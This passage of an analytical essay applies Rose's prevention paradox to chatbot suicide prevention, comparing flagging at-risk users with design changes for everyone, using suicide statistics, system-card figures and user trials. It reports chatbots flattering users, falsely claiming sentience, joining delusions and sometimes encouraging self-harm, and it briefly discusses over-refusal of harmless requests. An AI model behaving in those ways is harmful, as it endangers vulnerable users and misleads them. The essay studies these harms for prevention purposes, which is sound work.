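Rose developed the argument in *Strategy of prevention* (1981) and *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). It starts from the number of cases in a group, which is the group's size times its average risk. A very large group at low risk can therefore produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Rose's example in the 1985 paper was Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely with the mother's age.

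| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of babies with Down's syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% |
| 30 to 39 | 21% | 36% |
| 40 and over | 1% | 13% |

A mother in her early forties had almost 19 times the risk of a mother under 30. But so many mothers were under 30 that they had half of the affected babies. A programme that tested only women of 40 and over would have missed 87% of cases.

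The next premise is that many risks have no natural dividing line. Blood pressure, for example, follows a bell curve, and the danger rises gradually as blood pressure does. As *Combating Disease Mongering* explains, Rose argued that shifting the whole curve could achieve more than treating only the people at its far end. Even a small shift can have a large effect. If 5% of a population is above some danger line on a bell curve, lowering everyone's value by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of spread) reduces that to about 4%, a fall of nearly a fifth.

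Rose found a similar pattern in drinking. According to *Public mental health from an international perspective*, his analysis of the Intersalt study showed that problem drinking closely followed average alcohol consumption. Where average consumption was only 15 ml a week lower, there was considerably less problem drinking. This correlation doesn't prove that heavy drinkers will cut down if moderate drinkers do.

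The last premise concerns causes. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) summarises Rose's distinction between the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill, and the causes of incidence, which explain why a population has such a high rate of new cases. The two can be quite different. Rose imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would conclude that the disease was genetic, because smoking would not differ between the two groups.

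The same mistake is possible with chatbots. Suppose a model tends to agree with any user who says their life is hopeless. Because the model has this tendency with every user, a comparison of users who had a crisis with users who did not would probably miss its effect. The comparison would instead find personal differences, such as an earlier suicide attempt or a recent divorce. To find the model's effect, researchers would have to compare people who used different models, ideally assigned at random.

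Rose called the search for people in the greatest danger the "high-risk strategy", and crisis detection is an example of it. Changing how the chatbot behaves for all users is a "population strategy", his term for trying to lower everyone's risk.

"Prevention paradox" has more than one meaning. Rose used it for the fact that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes this alongside his point that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. This second meaning is the usual one in work on suicide and the one used here.

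In popular use, "prevention paradox" often means that successful prevention looks like an overreaction because the disaster never comes. *The paradox of prevention* says that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens" and gives the example of an imaginary television series whose viewers tune in to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. This is a publicity problem that could affect a measure aimed at ten people as easily as one aimed at a billion, and it doesn't affect which users the cases come from.

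### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Mental health researchers usually divide prevention into three levels. *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part II* (DeTore, Balogun and colleagues, 2025) defines universal prevention as a measure for everyone, whatever their risk. Selective prevention is for people who have a risk factor, such as a family history of mental illness, but no symptoms. Indicated prevention is for people with early symptoms that do not yet amount to a disorder.

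In *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026) think conversational AI could work at all three levels of prevention. On a general-purpose chatbot, changing how the model replies to everyone is universal prevention. Extra protection for teenagers is selective prevention, because it is based on age rather than symptoms. Responding to a user who has begun to sound hopeless is indicated prevention.

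A user who describes a plan to die is harder to classify. Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, applied Rose's idea to hospitals and described care for people who arrive suicidal as selective or indicated prevention. Obegi (2023), in *Distinguishing Prevention from Treatment in Suicide Prevention*, objected that these people already have the condition and need treatment. Turner and colleagues replied in *Reply to Obegi, J.H. Distinguishing Prevention from Treatment in Suicide Prevention* that some distressed people fit neither category, and that services built around high-risk patients turn these people away.

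Obegi seems right about users with a plan. A chatbot company can't excuse a poor reply to a suicidal user by pointing out that most deaths occur among other people. Once it has helped the people who are plainly in danger, it can use Rose's argument to decide where to look for further gains.

### Deaths among people rated low risk

Suicide appears to fit Rose's pattern closely. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) records suicides by people who had contact with mental health services in the year before their death. NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026) covers 18,602 such patients who died between 2013 and 2023. Among those whose immediate risk was recorded at the last contact, staff had judged it to be low or absent in 81% of cases (11,750 patients). This share did not change over the period. Nearly half of the patients had been in contact with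 services within a week of their death. Patients made up only 26% of all suicides.

The 81% of patients rated as low risk may really have been at low risk, and have accounted for most of the deaths because there were so many of them, as Rose would predict. Or they may have been at high risk that staff missed. NCISH studies people who died, so its figure can't show which explanation is right. If staff had also rated 81% of the surviving patients as low risk, the ratings would have been useless for predicting who would die. If they had instead rated 95% of survivors as low risk, for example, patients with a higher rating would have been over four times as likely to die as those rated low risk.

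Turner and colleagues' main evidence is a Swedish study of 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. About 84% had made a less lethal kind of attempt, and 10.5% of them died by suicide over the next 21 to 31 years. Those who had made one of the most lethal kinds had about six times the risk, but the larger group accounted for 74% of the deaths. This is a good reason to offer proper care to everyone who comes to hospital after an attempt. It is weaker evidence for measures aimed at the whole public, because even the lower-risk group in this study had a high risk of suicide.

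Other studies give mixed results. In the meta-analysis by Large and colleagues described earlier, high-risk groups accounted for 56% of suicides among psychiatric patients. For dementia, *How many future dementia cases would be missed* (Walsh, Wallace and colleagues) followed a population for 29 years and found that most cases arose in people at normal risk.

The closest parallel to a flag comes from Northern Ireland, which keeps a register of people who go to an emergency department with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. *Emergency department presentations with suicide and self-harm ideation* (Ross, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) linked this register to the death records of 1.66 million people. The 15,267 people on the register were 0.9% of the population and had about 15 times the suicide rate of everyone else. They accounted for 12.3% of suicides over nearly eight years. Rose's oldest mothers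 were similar, with 1% of births and 13% of cases. Both groups were at much higher risk than average but produced only about one case in eight.

### How much of the risk flagged users carry

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Let f be the share of users flagged, and r the risk of a flagged user divided by the risk of an unflagged one. The share of all deaths that occur among flagged users is:

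Share of deaths = f × r ÷ (f × r + 1 − f)

The table uses OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% for f. The last column again uses an assumed suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year across all ChatGPT users.

| Flagged users' risk, compared with other users | Share of deaths among flagged users | Deaths per 100,000 flagged users a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 2% | 150 |
| 100 times | 13% | 870 |
| 670 times | 50% | 3,300 |
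| 1,000 times | 60% | 4,000 |

Flagged users account for half of the deaths only when their risk is about 670 times that of other users. At any lower ratio, most deaths occur among users the system did not flag.

Nobody knows the true ratio, but hospital data suggest a plausible range. Goldman-Mellor, Olfson and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Suicide and Other Mortality With Emergency Department Presentation*, followed Californians for a year after an emergency department visit. Among those who had come with suicidal thoughts, the suicide rate was 385 per 100,000, or 31 times the rate in the matched general population. Among those who had harmed themselves, it was 693 per 100,000, or 57 times the matched rate. If 0.15% of users had risks that high, they would account for about 5% of suicides among users at the lower ratio and 9% at the higher one.

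Risk can be higher over a shorter period. NCISH recorded 2,250 suicides in the three months after patients left psychiatric hospital, or 13.9 per 10,000 discharges, and 301 of them were in the first week. The first-week deaths amount to about 19 per 100,000 discharges, equivalent to an annual rate of 970 per 100,000. Flagged ChatGPT users would need a rate more than three times as high to account for half of the deaths. Their rate could be that high in the hours after an explicit message about a plan, but it would be surprising over a whole week.

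If the ratio turned out to be in the high hundreds, Rose's argument would be much weaker. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, accepts that targeting can be more efficient when many cases arise in a high-risk group. Better detection that combines several warning signs could also concentrate the risk, but a looser threshold would not. Suppose the flagged 0.15% of users have 100 times the ordinary risk, and the system also flags another 0.8% who are at ordinary risk. It now flags six times as many people, but the flagged group's share of deaths rises only from 13% to 14%.

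The result also depends on how long a user counts as flagged. OpenAI's 0.15% is for one week, and different people have crises in different weeks. If 2% of users were flagged at some point in a year, they would account for half of that year's deaths at a risk ratio of only 49, and for 23% at the Northern Irish ratio of 15. A company that follows up for months could therefore reach more of the people who later die than one whose response ends with the conversation.

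### What data would reveal the ratio

Linking accounts to official records, as suggested earlier for a trial, would also reveal this ratio. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* linked death records to registrations with MindSpot, an Australian online clinic. Of 59,033 people who registered for an assessment, 90 died by suicide. Registrants' suicide rate in the two years after their last contact was nearly five times the national rate.

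Linking records requires more than an email address. Goldman-Mellor and colleagues used details such as social security numbers and birth dates, and excluded about 12% of patient records because they lacked a valid social security number. Chatbot users would have to supply similar information, preferably to an independent body. The sample size would be manageable. Among 100,000 flagged users, we would expect about 870 suicides in a year if their risk stayed at 100 times that of other users, and about 100 if it stayed at 10 times. Researchers would also need a much larger sample of unflagged users for comparison.

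They could also start from the deaths, as NCISH does. With families' permission, a coroner could ask the company whether someone who died had used the chatbot in their last week and whether it had flagged them. If 10% of users who died had been flagged, and 0.15% of all users are flagged each week, the ratio is about 74. This needs far fewer records, but families who agree may not be typical, and it would miss people whose accounts nobody knows about.

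Surveys would be a poor substitute. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 2,000 young people who had called a Chinese suicide hotline. Of those reached, 16.8% had a suicidal act within a year. The 17.2% of callers whom the researchers could not reach had more often reported a strong intention to die than those they did reach.

### From unflagged deaths to a change for everyone

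Even if a company learned that 87% of suicides were among users it had not flagged, it should change the chatbot for everyone only if the change would lower risk for low-risk users, do very little harm, and be something the company could deliver.

The condition about low-risk people is the hardest to meet, partly because "unflagged" doesn't mean "at low risk". For example, *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions* (van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of people have a period of early symptoms before a first psychotic episode. Yet one London clinic for people with such symptoms had seen only 4.1% of the area's patients before they became psychotic, and a similar clinic in Melbourne had seen 13.7%. Most cases came from outside the clinics, but many of those people had been at high risk without being identified. If the same is true of unflagged chatbot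 users, better detection might help them more than a small change for everyone.

A universal change must also affect something that causes suicides. Many people who die by suicide will never have discussed their troubles with a chatbot, so kinder replies to sad messages can't help them. Evidence from schools also suggests caution. DeTore and colleagues report that universal mental health programmes generally have small and mixed effects, and cite a meta-analysis in which targeted programmes worked better. One combined course on drugs and mental health reduced drinking, anxiety and depression for up to two and a half years, but the benefit was gone after five years. The Good Behavior Game, which uses rules and rewards to manage classrooms, is an encouraging exception. Children who had played it at six or seven were less aggressive and used fewer drugs 14 years later.

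Any harms from a population-wide measure have to be tiny because everyone is exposed to them. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes people who quote Rose for forgetting his warning about a "worrisome" balance of benefit and risk. Rose's example was clofibrate, a drug that lowered cholesterol. In a large trial, it seemed to kill more people than it saved, even though only about one patient in 1,000 had fatal complications each year. Universal mental health measures can also go wrong. In a trial with 8,376 British pupils, a mindfulness course did not improve mental health. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that some pupils may have felt worse after learning to pay attention to their thoughts.

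Rose therefore thought it reasonable to presume that removing an unnatural exposure such as tobacco smoke was safe, but he wanted evidence that adding something new, such as a drug, was safe. *A conceptual framework for good preventive practices (or for quaternary prevention)* makes a similar distinction between "reductive" and "additive" measures. On this reasoning, a company needs less evidence to stop a chatbot from encouraging despair than to give every user a daily mood check. But removing a harmful behavior can also have side effects, since a model trained to avoid one kind of reply may become colder in general.

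Chatbots differ most from Rose's examples in how interventions are delivered. Persuading a country to eat less salt takes decades, and each person has to keep eating less. A chatbot company can change every user's experience in an afternoon without asking anyone to do anything, but it can also spread a mistake just as fast.

Measuring the benefit is harder. Any suicide prevention trial needs very many participants, and *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* notes that measures aimed at everyone may also be too unspecific to show an effect. Chatbot companies can at least randomly assign users to different versions.

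### Is it really a paradox?

Van der Gaag and colleagues, citing the philosopher Stephen John, write that Rose's paradox "is not in fact a paradox" and that health services can combine both strategies. Doctors still treat high blood pressure, for example, even though most heart attacks happen to people without it. They add that public campaigns are expensive and sometimes not worth the cost, whereas treating people with early signs of psychosis saved money over both 18 months and four years. Some of these researchers helped create the clinics they are defending, but their argument about blood pressure is still sound.

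The prevention paradox limits what targeting high-risk people can achieve, but it doesn't make targeting useless. If flagged users account for 13% of deaths, helping them can prevent up to 13%, which for ChatGPT's users would be about 10,000 deaths a year under the earlier assumptions. No real response would come close to preventing them all. Still, *It has to be better, otherwise we will get stuck* claims too much when it says that seeking out high-risk people "is not effective at the population level" because of the paradox.

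Some hospitals use a combined approach. Turner and colleagues describe an Australian mental health service that gave patients who came in suicidal the same basic package of care, including a safety plan and rapid follow-up, whatever their risk rating. It also assessed each person's needs. Return visits for suicide attempts were 35% lower among patients who received the package. As more people entered the programme, however, staff struggled to complete every step. A service can in principle use both strategies, but they still compete for the same staff and money.

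In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John finds that combining the high-risk and population strategies doesn't remove the conflict between them. We have one ethical reason to help the people in most danger and another to do the most good overall, and sometimes we can't do both. Even an expert on the population strategy can find it natural to target the few. John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk about Rose, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving at just over 80 on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after boy-racers instead.

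A chatbot company with 50 engineers to assign faces John's conflict. Assigning them all to a general improvement may prevent more deaths, but the company would have to explain that choice to the family of someone who had clearly said they were going to die. I doubt arithmetic alone would persuade them. It is reasonable to give extra weight to people who have asked for help, as long as the company admits that other people may die as a result.

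### Small burdens on many people

Rose's original worry was that each person gains very little. Suppose a change cut every ChatGPT user's risk of suicide by 1%. At 10 deaths per 100,000 a year, it would prevent about 800 deaths annually among 800 million users and lower each user's annual risk by an average of one in a million. For someone with 40 years left to live, that adds about 21 minutes of life expectancy per year of use. If the change wasted more than three and a half seconds of that person's time each day, it would take more time than it added. This crude estimate leaves out grief, injury and distress, but it shows that a burden placed on every user has to be very small.

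In *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, Thompson (2018) argues that the important trade-offs are within each person's life. A driver puts up with a seat belt for a small chance that it will save their life. The same person bears the burden and stands to benefit, so nobody is sacrificed for anybody else, and the driver might well accept the trade-off.

This defence works less well for suicide, because the risk is much more uneven. The same change gives a user with a tenth of the average risk about two minutes of life expectancy, and a user with 100 times the average risk 35 hours. People at low risk mostly bear the burden for the safety of others. That can still be fair when the burden is a slightly more careful reply, since most people accept minor inconveniences to protect strangers, and few can be sure they will never be in crisis themselves. It is harder to justify when the burden is heavy or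 keeps falling on the same people, such as novelists who can no longer get help writing a realistic death.

### Who gains from a change for everyone

Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued against Rose in 2008 that a change can lower the average risk and still widen the gap between groups. As Dockweiler and colleagues summarise it, already advantaged people may find it easier to benefit from a public health measure, which leaves disadvantaged people relatively worse off.

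This could happen with a chatbot. Encouraging every user to talk to a doctor or a trusted friend helps people who have one the most. A safer way of replying may work better in English than in languages with less training data, and paying subscribers may get the improved model first.

Targeting doesn't automatically solve the problem. Dockweiler and colleagues describe an "algorithmic prevention paradox", in which AI tailors its help more precisely to individuals while becoming less able to change the conditions that put them at risk. A system may adjust its advice for a user who lives in a poor area, but this doesn't reduce the area's poverty. Their paper is a conceptual argument about substance use and offers no measurements. The paradox applies less to the chatbot's own behaviour, which is part of every user's surroundings and which the company can change directly.

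Frohlich and Potvin's objection applies more strongly to changes that require effort from users than to changes that work without it. A company could test this by comparing the effects across languages, age groups, and free and paid accounts, and could give extra support to any group that benefits less.

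## Whether design changes for all users prevent more harm

Changing a chatbot for everyone can only prevent harm that depends on how the chatbot behaves, so it matters where a crisis comes from. Some users are already in crisis when they start a chat. A woman who has been suicidal since she lost her job may open ChatGPT at two in the morning because nobody else is awake. In other cases, the chatbot causes the crisis or makes it worse. It might agree with a lonely man, night after night, that his friends have given up on him, until he stops answering their calls.

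Many real cases must be a mixture, and nobody knows the proportions. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK. Of those who had used a chatbot to support their mental health, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. People can't reliably say what would have happened without the chatbot, but if these answers are roughly right, both help and harm are common, and a poorly designed change could reduce the help along with the harm.

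What a company owes its users also depends on what caused the crisis. If its chatbot overlooks a crisis, the company has missed a chance to help, but if the chatbot talks somebody into one, the company has helped to cause it. Most people would judge the second failure more harshly, even if it were rarer.

### Changes for everyone, and changes that wait for distress

| Change | What the system must recognise first | Harm it mainly addresses |
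|---|---|---|
| Less flattery and automatic agreement | Nothing | Caused or worsened by the chatbot |
| Fewer claims to have feelings or a human-like life | Nothing | Caused or worsened by the chatbot |
| Limits on memory | Nothing | Caused or worsened by the chatbot |
| Break reminders | A long session | Caused or worsened by the chatbot |
| Withholding method information | The subject of the request | Both |
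| Supportive replies and referrals | Distress in the user | Brought by the user |
| Notice to a relative | Serious danger to the user | Brought by the user |

Rose's distinction between helping everyone and finding the few in danger is clear in the top and bottom rows of this table. Supportive replies involve both, because every user has a model trained to give them, but the model must first detect the user's distress. Peart and colleagues found that most models respond badly when warning signs come one at a time, so users who reveal distress that way get effectively no benefit from the training.

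One way to classify a design change is to ask whether it would alter the reply to a user who seems well. Reducing flattery would, but training a chatbot in how to answer suicidal users shouldn't, so that training is a form of targeted detection even though the company installs it for everyone. It therefore has a sensitivity and a false alarm rate, like any other flag, though its false alarms do little damage.

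### The precedent of restricting lethal means

The best evidence that a change for everyone can prevent suicide comes from restricting access to lethal means. These measures make a dangerous product safer or harder to get for the whole population, without identifying who is at risk.

The classic case is British domestic gas, which became far less toxic during the 1960s and early 1970s for reasons other than suicide prevention. Clarke and Mayhew, in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), reported that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975, so if nothing else changed, few people can have switched to another method.

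The Samaritans, a helpline charity, also grew quickly in the same years, and some researchers gave it part of the credit for the fall in suicides. Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978) compared towns that had a Samaritans branch with similar towns that did not, and found no sign that the branches had lowered the suicide rate. A re-analysis by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) was less favourable to the gas explanation, because a rise in deaths by other methods offset part of the gain among younger people.

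Pesticide bans may have saved even more lives. Sri Lanka banned the most toxic products in stages, and its suicide rate fell by about 70% in the two decades after 1995. Knipe, Gunnell and Eddleston (2017) estimated that the bans had saved 93,000 lives, though better hospital care probably explains some of the fall in the suicide rate. Attempts do not seem to have fallen much, which suggests that the bans worked mainly by making attempts less deadly. Gunnell, Knipe and colleagues (2017) reviewed bans in six countries and found that pesticide suicides fell in five, but total suicides fell in only three. Few of the studies they reviewed used the strongest methods.

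The evidence on smaller paracetamol packs, which Britain introduced in 1998, is more disputed. Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated 765 fewer paracetamol deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years, a 43% reduction. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) had pointed out that deaths from other drugs fell at about the same time, so the law might not have caused the decline. Hawton and colleagues found a similar reduction after allowing for trends in other methods, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause.

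Even if the law prevented all 765 deaths over just over 11 years, that is about 68 a year. England and Wales had roughly 5,000 suicides a year in that period, so a 43% cut in one kind of death amounted to a 1% to 2% cut in all suicides.

Means restriction can save lives just by delaying an attempt, because suicidal crises are often short and most people who survive one don't go on to die by suicide. In the Swedish study described earlier, about nine in ten people who had made a less lethal kind of attempt had not died by suicide decades later.

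Withholding method information is the chatbot measure most like these, and the analogy is weaker than it looks. Britain replaced the gas in every kitchen, but a company can only remove information from its own chatbot. A user can open a search engine or another company's model within seconds, and nobody can take back what the user already knows. A rough formula for the effect of any means restriction is:

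Reduction in suicides = share that depend on the means × share of those people who do not find a substitute

Gas accounted for over 40% of suicides, and the share of those people who would not have switched to another method seems to have been high. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of suicides among chatbot users depend on information from the chatbot, and that 80% of those people would find it elsewhere. Withholding the information would then reduce suicides among users by 5% × 20%, or 1%.

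Marzuk and colleagues (1993) studied suicides in New York City after the publication of a bestselling book about suicide methods. Suicides by a method the book recommended rose from 8 to 33 in a year, but the total number of suicides hardly changed. The information seems to have influenced people's choice of method more than the number of deaths, although a small increase in the total would have been hard to detect in a single city.

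Safer gas also worked just as well for cooking, whereas refusing to discuss suicide methods can frustrate a nurse, a crime writer or a parent who wants to make the house safe. Withholding operational detail is still easy to justify, because most users lose nothing and a company shouldn't supply the means of a death just because someone else might.

### Safer replies

Companies have published far more about what their models write than about what happens to users. The best-known figures are from October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its policy.

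| Subject | Estimated cut in real traffic | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% | 97% |

Emotional reliance comes closest to being a harm the chatbot itself causes. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, the same share that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company trained the model to encourage these users to spend time with other people.

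The gains are large, and clinicians who compared the new model's answers with the older GPT-4o's also found 52% fewer bad answers on self-harm and suicide. But all of these results measure replies against OpenAI's own policy. If one in every 100 suicides among users would not have happened without a bad reply, 65% fewer bad replies would prevent 0.65% of those suicides. If the share were one in 20, the same reduction would prevent 3.25%. OpenAI has published nothing that helps to choose between these figures.

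Later models can also lose some of the improvement in replies. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health in a later OpenAI system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), compared with 0.944 for the October version of GPT-5, so its failure rate was roughly double. On emotional reliance, the score dropped from 0.986 to 0.945. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports slightly different scores for the October model, 0.926 and 0.976, so small differences between system cards mean little.

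OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a simulated user adapts to the model's answers over a long conversation about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with policy rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 90.1% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a tripling of noncompliant replies. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in noncompliant replies when it tried the new model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. If a test can't reliably predict how a model replies in real conversations, it can't reliably show whether those replies prevent harm.

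Performance appears to have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model improved significantly on conversations where no single message reveals an intention to self-harm, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests.

A simple change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, can improve how a chatbot responds to all users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations without a system prompt and 94% with the one that everyone on Claude.ai gets. The margins of error are 14 and 7 percentage points, respectively, so the improvement exceeds the uncertainty in the measurements, though its exact size is unclear.

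Some people who talk to Claude don't get that prompt, because they use products that other companies have built on the same model. Saltz and Leibowicz divide safety measures into those in a company's policy, in the model and in the product. A measure in the model is present in every product built on it, while a measure in one product protects only that product's users.

### Chat logs from people who were harmed

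*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest view of harm that a chatbot may have caused or worsened. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and one user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

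More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or affirmed the user's ideas. In 37.5% of messages the chatbot attributed grand importance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

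Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases, which is alarming among just 19 people. Most of the messages involved GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

These logs are good evidence that chatbots can join in a user's delusions. They can't show how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed. They also can't show that flattery was the cause. If chatbots flatter everyone, the logs of unharmed people would also contain a lot of flattery, much as everyone smokes in Rose's imaginary country. And long conversations may encourage declarations of love, rather than declarations of love making conversations longer. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give different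 people different chatbots.

### Trials that measured people

Several trials have done this or something close to it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking.

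Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using AI assistants, rather than the effect of their design, by blocking them altogether.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result for users |
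|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Voice or text; personal, impersonal or open topics | Slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice, but not with heavy use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Relationship-seeking or distant; with or without memory | More attachment, no discernible effect on emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Satisfaction with social life 5.51 out of 7 with flattery, 5.70 with a neutral chatbot |
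| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks without AI, or one day | Loneliness lower by 0.10 standard deviations |

All four studies measured people, which makes them more informative than a system card. None reported an effect on self-harm or suicide, and all were far too small to detect one.

A well-known result of the trial by Fang and colleagues is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The trial can't show that heavier use caused this, because it didn't assign people to use ChatGPT more, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. The voice result is also uncertain, because it adjusts for time spent with the chatbot. The voices increased that time, so the adjustment could distort the comparison.

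Kirk and colleagues found the clearest effect of a design choice. On scales of 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher on sadness at parting from it and 10 points higher on feeling understood. For roughly every 23 people who had such a chatbot instead of a distant one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence. The effect was greatest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, not far above the typical level in models released in 2025.

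Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory, but it made almost no difference to their health or wellbeing. The case for limiting memory to protect users is therefore weak so far.

The flattery result is plausible but modest. People who talked to the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, and enjoyed that time only a little less. Ibrahim and colleagues think they enjoyed it less because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI saw others more often and were still less lonely two weeks after they could use it again. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so a chatbot may affect someone's social life without acting like a friend.

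Not every trial found an effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health.

The null results don't show that design has no effect on suicide. Kirk and colleagues estimated an effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. On Rose's bell curve, if 5% of people are beyond some danger line, moving everyone 0.05 standard deviations away from it reduces that to 4.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a fall of a tenth in the number of people in danger, or a rise of about the same size.

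OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its announcement gave no figures on whether people take the breaks or feel better for them.

### What users could lose

Some people will lose support that was helping them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial, loneliness fell in both groups but faster among those who had the AI programme. A programme built for mental health differs from a general-purpose chatbot, but the result suggests that conversations with AI can do good.

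Sudden changes can themselves harm users. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on Replika, a companion app, in which users reported intense loss after the company altered or ended the relationship. Similarly, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. So a company that wants less dependence should probably make its chatbot somewhat less warm, and do so gradually.

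The net effect of a design change is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that for every 100 suicides among chatbot users, chatbots contribute decisively to 4, and another 6 people would have died without a chatbot's help. A change that halves the chatbot's influence, both harmful and helpful, would prevent 2 deaths and cause 3, resulting in one more death overall. A change that halves only the harmful influence would prevent 2 deaths and cause none. Both changes might look equally safe in a test that counts only harmful replies.

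These design changes seem to make chatbots only slightly less useful, if at all. With its system prompt, Claude refused 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, up from 0% without it. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the distant chatbots just as helpful as the relationship-seeking ones.

The objection that design changes for all users are paternalistic is harder to dismiss. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. A company that takes it away overrides these adults' preference to reduce a risk most of them will never face.

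Preferences from one short conversation may not last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others, but that gap had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session. Flattery also comes partly from training chatbots on what people like in the moment, so keeping it is as much the company's choice as removing it. A reasonable compromise is to make the less flattering style the default and let adults choose another, though the people who switch back may include those most at risk.

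### The break-even point

How much would a change for everyone have to achieve to prevent more harm than finding the users in danger? Let N be the number of cases, such as suicides, that would occur among all users in a year. Four shares decide the comparison:

- s is the share of cases that occur among flagged users.
- c is the share of those cases that the response reaches.
- e is the reduction in risk for the people it reaches.
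- d is the reduction in all cases from the universal change.

Targeted detection starts with N × s cases among flagged users, reaches N × s × c of them and prevents N × s × c × e. The universal change prevents N × d. N appears on both sides and cancels, so the universal change prevents more when:

d > s × c × e

If flagged users are at 100 times the risk of others, s is 13%. Sona's counsellors reached 42% of the people with alerts in their second phase, so this estimate uses 42% for c. If help cuts risk by 30%, the bar is 13% × 42% × 30%, or about 1.6%. That is about 1,300 deaths a year, based on the earlier assumption of 80,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users.

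| Assumption | s | c | e | Bar for the universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13% | 42% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Flagged users account for most cases | 60% | 42% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Help works about as well as in trials of suicide prevention programmes | 13% | 42% | 6% | 0.3% |
| The only response is a helpline number, and one in 20 calls | 13% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
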